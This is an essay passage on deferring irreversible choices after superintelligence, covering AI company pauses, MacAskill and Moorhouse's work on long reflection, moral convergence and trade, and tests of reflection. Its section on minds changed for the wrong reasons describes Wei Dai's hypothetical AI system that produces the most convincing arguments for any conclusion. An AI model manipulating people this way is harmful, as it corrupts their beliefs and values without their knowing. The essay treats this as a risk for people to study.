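A company with a small lead can't pause for long without falling behind. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the November essay, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If so, a company that used its whole lead for caution could wait a year at most. The same account notes that Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Decades of restraint would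 need rules that also bound Google and the Chinese companies, and none of the waits in the table came from such rules.

Some critics doubt that Anthropic gave up much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The company also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company's share-sale prospectus had already disclosed a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Companies may well be sincere, but rivals who can't verify a pause have little reason to join it.

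Anthropic says it competes at the frontier partly to show others that responsible practices are possible. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that by racing to superintelligence, Anthropic also encourages everybody else to race, and that it could set the same example from second place. If he is right, Anthropic is asking for slower progress while adding to the pressure that makes slowing down difficult.

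The reasons for these pauses also make them a limited guide to deferral. OpenAI stopped because a model had gained internet access, and restarted after its engineers had repaired the faults. Most engineers can agree on whether a security hole is closed. There is no comparable test for whether humanity has thought long enough about digital minds, so a deferral would be harder to end by agreement and easier to dismiss as pointless. People may also be unwilling to wait 30 years for a philosophical debate, even if they would wait six weeks to prevent a theft.

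The comparison is more discouraging for some postponed choices than for others. The companies delayed work on their main product, for which customers were already paying. A company that agrees not to send probes to other stars probably won't lose any customers over it in the next few years, so governments could find that restraint much easier to secure. But AI companies may create digital minds simply by improving what they sell. The 2026 pauses are fairly direct evidence about that case, and they suggest that voluntary restraint will last only for months.

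Amodei's legal waiting period would be more reliable than a promise, but it would add little time unless officials extended it. Even if it added 90 days to every new generation of models, ten generations would take only about two and a half years longer. An agency that could extend each wait could delay AI for longer, but it would also have the wide discretion that worries Bostrom. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but doesn't discuss how to control the officials who could switch it off.

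Expiry dates would limit the power of those officials, but a long deferral would then depend on many renewal votes. If governments agreed to five-year terms and had a 90% chance of renewing each one, a 30-year deferral would need five renewals and have a 59% chance of lasting. A 100-year deferral would need 19 renewals and have about a 14% chance.

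## Would reflection lead to better choices?

Governments gain nothing by renewing a deferral for decades unless people choose better at the end than they would have at the start. How much better they must choose depends on the risk of disaster while they wait. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of disaster over a century is 9.5%, so on the total view the future chosen after the wait must be worth about 10.5% more than the one people would have chosen at once. After 10,000 years at the same risk, it must be worth 22,000 times as much. The test is stricter for people now alive, who gain only if the better choices come within their lifetimes.

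### A stop on the way

MacAskill thinks people can improve their odds of making a good choice before they know what they will choose. In *Viatopia*, which Forethought published in January 2026, he contrasts his approach with utopian planning and piecemeal reform. Utopian planners decide what the ideal society looks like and try to build it, and he expects their descendants to find the result abhorrent. Piecemeal reformers, in the tradition of the philosopher Karl Popper, solve the most urgent problem, then the next. MacAskill has more sympathy for them, but thinks their method fails when many huge problems arrive at once. For example, a government may have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. If it fixes only what is urgent, it may choose quick gains that make the long-term future worse.

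MacAskill would aim for a viatopia instead. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), a forum version of the essay, he counts a society as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A society with a 60% chance of such a future and a 40% chance of extinction would qualify.

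The long reflection is one design for a viatopia. Another could be the world the philosopher Robert Nozick described, in which many communities hold different ideals, anyone may leave, and nobody may impose an ideal on the rest. MacAskill thinks reflection might not take long, because superintelligence could do much of the thinking. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI-assisted reflection could achieve more in a few years than people could in 1,000. If three years were enough, a society with a background risk of 0.1% would need to improve its choice by only 0.3%.

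MacAskill borrows John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which rational people want whatever else they want. The equivalents for a society include the abundance, knowledge and safety that would come first under deferral, along with the ability to avoid war and to gain from trade. But a rich and peaceful society can still choose badly, so he adds conditions for good judgement. Many futures should stay possible, people should be able and willing to examine their values, and better arguments should win over time. Decisions should help people get what they value, and this arrangement should be hard to overturn.

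A forum reader, David Mathers, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia would be better at describing viatopia. One answer is that people have some experience with institutions that keep options open and correct mistakes, such as courts and elections, but none with perfect societies. Mathers also noticed that the list doesn't mention concentration of power, which could defeat every item on it.

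Wei Dai raises a deeper worry, that people disagree about which arguments are better. He also thinks that most people lack the ability or philosophical training to examine their values well, and that they often take moral positions to gain status, though few will admit it. He suspects that fixing this would take a breakthrough in metaphilosophy (the study of how to do philosophy) convincing enough for everyone to accept.

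### How far could a good future fall short?

Long reflection has little point if almost any peaceful, prosperous future is nearly as good as the best possible one. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) tests this idea by imagining a "common-sense utopia". In it, a hundred billion happy people live on a restored Earth, or beyond it if they like, and may do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Animals and digital minds hardly suffer.

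Even this world could lose most of its potential value. Its citizens might leave nearly all of space empty, which would be a vast loss on the total view. They might own digital minds and be wrong to do so, even if the minds enjoy their work. They might ban the most valuable experiences, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. No cautious option is acceptable to every moral view. If digital minds get votes, they could soon outnumber humans and control society, which would be a disaster on views that give human values special importance.

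Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to illustrate how a single flaw can remove most of a future's value. They give a future a random score between 0 and 1 on several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and multiply the scores to get its value. With five factors, the average score on each is 0.5, but the average future is worth 0.03. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth is worth less than 0.07.

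The result depends heavily on the number of factors. With ten, the average future is worth 0.001. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* also criticises the model for leaving out futures with negative value. A universe full of misery is worse than an empty one, so reflection might help a society more by preventing a terrible choice than by perfecting a good one.

Views on which value rises in proportion to resources are very demanding. On such a view, an ideal society that fills the Milky Way achieves only one 20-billionth of what humanity could achieve by filling every galaxy within reach. Someone who holds this view should prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this can seem fanatical, but they find that most views on which value has an upper limit are demanding too. For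 instance, if the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is such a small part of the total that its value still rises roughly in proportion to resources.

Many people will still favor the common-sense utopia, and reflection has much less to offer them. Suppose that world is worth 90% of the best possible. Even perfect reflection could then add only 11% to its value, which barely makes up for a century's wait at a background risk of 0.1% a year. If the future without reflection would be worth only 7% of the best possible, raising it to 7.7% would be enough to make up for the same wait. Moorhouse cautions in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one need not be barren, since our own world without any of its harm and pain might be worth just as little.

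### Will people come to agree?

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in Forethought's series, MacAskill and Moorhouse say they think it's unlikely that most people with power would find the correct moral view and act on it, even under reasonably good conditions. They don't give a probability.

Today's agreement on health, wealth and freedom doesn't reassure them, because people have done so little moral reflection that their views have barely had a chance to diverge. Some agreement also comes from pressure. In 1890, after pressure from the US government to end polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a divine revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

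Past moral progress is also weak evidence that reflection would lead to better choices. People who grew up with modern values tend to think that history has moved in the right direction. Much of the progress also came from wronged groups who protested and went on strike for themselves. Chickens can't protest or strike, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then argue that convergence is doubtful whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, the truth may be strange and demanding, and people who learn it may not care. If moral beliefs always motivate people to act on them, people may avoid learning the truth, as they avoid a lecture on how much they should give to charity. If there are no moral facts, two people can reason without error and still reach different conclusions. Even two people who came to believe that only pleasure matters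 would need to agree on which pleasures are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

*For A Deep Reflection* replies that careful thought is useful anyway. Someone who wants to make the universe as beautiful as possible should think hard about how to do it, even if beauty is only a matter of taste. This is a good reason for each person to reflect, but it doesn't give humanity a shared plan. A faction that doesn't expect people to agree might even seize power instead of waiting.

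MacAskill and Moorhouse use rough numbers to argue against seizing power. Suppose nobody's values ever converge, and a person with a billionth of all power increases it a hundredfold. By that person's standards, the gain is about a millionth of the value of having total power. If broad convergence is possible, the future is already worth far more, and they think a career spent improving it could easily achieve more than that gain.

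### Trading instead of agreeing

People who never agree can still make deals. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) made an early case that groups with different values may all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. In Forethought's example, most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants to fill space with as much well-being as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave all the other galaxies to the minority, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted.

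Groups can also share the same resources. If some people care only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom, they could build one society whose members have both. A minority who care about digital minds could pay everyone else to treat those minds well, if that were cheap. Superintelligence might help by finding such deals and making contracts that nobody can break.

Trade is the main reason MacAskill has become more hopeful. In *What We Owe The Future*, he put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. Arguments about convergence and trade led him to raise this to nearly 10%, and after more analysis he settled on 5–10%. This subjective estimate still implies that humanity will probably miss most of what it could achieve.

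Deals are most likely to fail between groups that each want as many resources as possible for one purpose. Two religions that both value worship but follow different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. A majority might also ban what a minority values most. If only a few people hold power, there may be nobody to bargain for the correct view.

Threats could do even more damage. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he pays her. On many moral views, bad outcomes matter more than good ones, so carrying out just a few threats could cancel most of the value of the future. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is worth trying hard to prevent this, even if that means giving up other benefits, but they haven't studied how to do it. Little has been published on the subject because spreading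 the idea can make threats more likely.

Waiting can make trade harder. Early on, many people would be satisfied with goods that require only a tiny share of the universe's resources, such as health and security. Once they are enormously rich, they may want more galaxies. Forethought notes that reflection may also lead more people to the view that twice the resources are twice as good, and people with this view find it hardest to share. Supporters of deferral may therefore want some agreements made before reflection begins, even though the parties won't yet know what they would want afterward.

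### Would those in charge want to reflect?

Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and they ask those advisers how to carry out their plans, not whether the plans are wrong. Having superintelligent advisers wouldn't by itself change that. Many people would also reject the conclusions that reflection would lead them to. Someone buying their partner a birthday present may suspect that years of ethical thought would persuade them to give their partner's interests no more weight than anyone else's, and still buy the present.

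Forethought's figures on billionaires cast doubt on some optimists' hope that people will spend more altruistically once they are rich enough to satisfy their selfish wants. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Better technology would also give them more to buy for themselves, including longer lives or copies of themselves.

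*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes the related objection that leaving moral questions to later generations works best where it is least needed, because if thoughtful, modest altruists end up in control, they will already have avoided most bad futures. A defender can answer that deferral can work even if the people in charge aren't virtuous. Rules that stop any one group from deciding alone would protect a reflective minority, who could then trade for what they care about. That answer depends on power staying spread out during the wait.

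### Minds changed for the wrong reasons

People might reflect sincerely and still end up with worse values because AI had misled them. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai argues that defending people against manipulation by AI may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take decades or longer. He therefore thinks a decades-long pause in AI development may be needed, whereas under deferral people would have powerful AI throughout the reflection. Dai has imagined a system that, given any conclusion and any audience, produces the arguments most likely to convince that audience. A society full of such systems could be repeatedly persuaded of false conclusions.

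One reply is that AI could also warn people about arguments designed to persuade them. But training a system to tell sound philosophy from persuasive philosophy is hard without an agreed set of right answers. Developers can check a proof or run a program, so AI may improve faster at mathematics and coding than at ethics. Dai and Moorhouse discuss this possible lag in Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy?* People also protect themselves from manipulation by ignoring clever arguments and asking whether they trust the speaker, but this makes them harder to correct when they are wrong.

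Stocker doubts that philosophers can work out ethics apart from ordinary life. MacAskill used Aristotle, a brilliant and morally serious man who defended slavery, to show how badly a society can mislead its thinkers. Stocker answers that a writer's circumstances may produce the strengths of a great work as well as its faults. Thucydides wanted his history of the Peloponnesian War to last forever, but he could not have written it without living through the war.

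People engaged in a long reflection might also excuse whatever their society was built on. Stocker asks whether they would grant moral value to AI minds if their society had created and destroyed trillions of them along the way. Putting off radical change would raise this problem from the start if it relied on possibly conscious AI systems to find cures.

Supporters can reply that ordinary life would continue while radical change is deferred, and that Nozick's communities would let people test many ideals by living with them. This would not work for steps as hard to undo as settling a galaxy.

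Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Stocker also suspects that some good ways of life exclude one another. Athens gave many citizens a say in politics, while Sparta demanded military service under kings and aristocrats, and no city could have been fully like both. Separate communities can accommodate much of this conflict, but they can't settle questions on which everyone must accept the same answer, such as whether to leave other stars alone.

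### Is reflection worth more than preventing extinction?

In *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?*, Arel (2025) tried to quantify the value of reflection and concluded that one more unit of work on reflection is plausibly worth five times as much as the same work on AI safety.

He began with a break-even case. Work on the two causes is equally valuable if humanity has a 44% chance of security from extinction and a 33% chance of successful reflection, success multiplies the future's value by ten, and the two chances are equally easy to raise. A simple formula reproduces these numbers. Let S be the chance of security and R the chance of successful reflection once humanity is secure. The future is then worth

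S × (1 + 9R).

Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.01 × (1 + 9R), or about 0.04. Raising R by one point adds 0.01 × 9S, also about 0.04. If success multiplied the future's value by a million instead of ten, work on reflection would be only a third more valuable than work on security, because people have to survive before they can benefit from reflecting.

The advantage for reflection comes mostly from Arel's claim that few people work on it. He roughly estimates that 1,200 people work on AI safety and at most 100 on reflection, so the next person to work on reflection should find easier opportunities. That would follow if the problems were similarly hard, but a field can also be small because nobody knows how to make progress. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill calls uncertainty about whether people can do much to improve the future "the strongest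 argument against the better futures perspective".

Arel's comparison also requires that reflection doesn't significantly raise extinction risk, but a long wait might. If reflecting took a century at a background risk of 0.1% a year, S would fall from 44% to about 40%. The chance of successful reflection would have to rise from 33% to 38% to offset that. Arel published the summary for review and said he did not endorse any of its conclusions, so the factor of five is best treated as a first guess.

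### How would anyone know it was working?

People can't check moral conclusions against known answers, but they can look for signs that reflection is improving their views and not just changing them. A change of view is more credible if it survives new arguments, including its opponents' best ones. It also shouldn't depend on the order in which people heard the arguments. Suppose two similar groups hear the same arguments about voting rights for digital minds in different orders. If the group that hears the case in favour first ends up supporting those rights, and the group that hears it last ends up opposing them, neither has learned much about digital minds.

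Agreement between people who started with very different views would be better evidence. Suppose three groups, one religious, one utilitarian and one mainly concerned with nature, worked separately on a question with ten possible answers. If they chose at random, all three would agree only one time in a hundred. But their agreement would mean little if they had all consulted the same AI model, or if dissenters expected to lose their jobs, so the groups would need separate advisers and secret ballots.

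Organisers could also test the process on arguments they knew to be bad. They might ask an AI system to write a persuasive case for a false claim about history or statistics, mix it in with honest arguments, and count how many participants accepted it. Participants who were easily fooled about facts would probably be misled about values too. Another test would be to train an AI system only on texts from before 1700 and see whether a method of reflection led it to condemn slavery. Judges would still mark the answer by today's values, but a method that failed would deserve little trust.

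Results like these could help people decide when to stop reflecting. If opinion still changed with every new argument after 30 years, people would have little reason to expect much from another 30. Governments could then divide up whatever can be divided and keep the ban only on steps that later generations couldn't undo.
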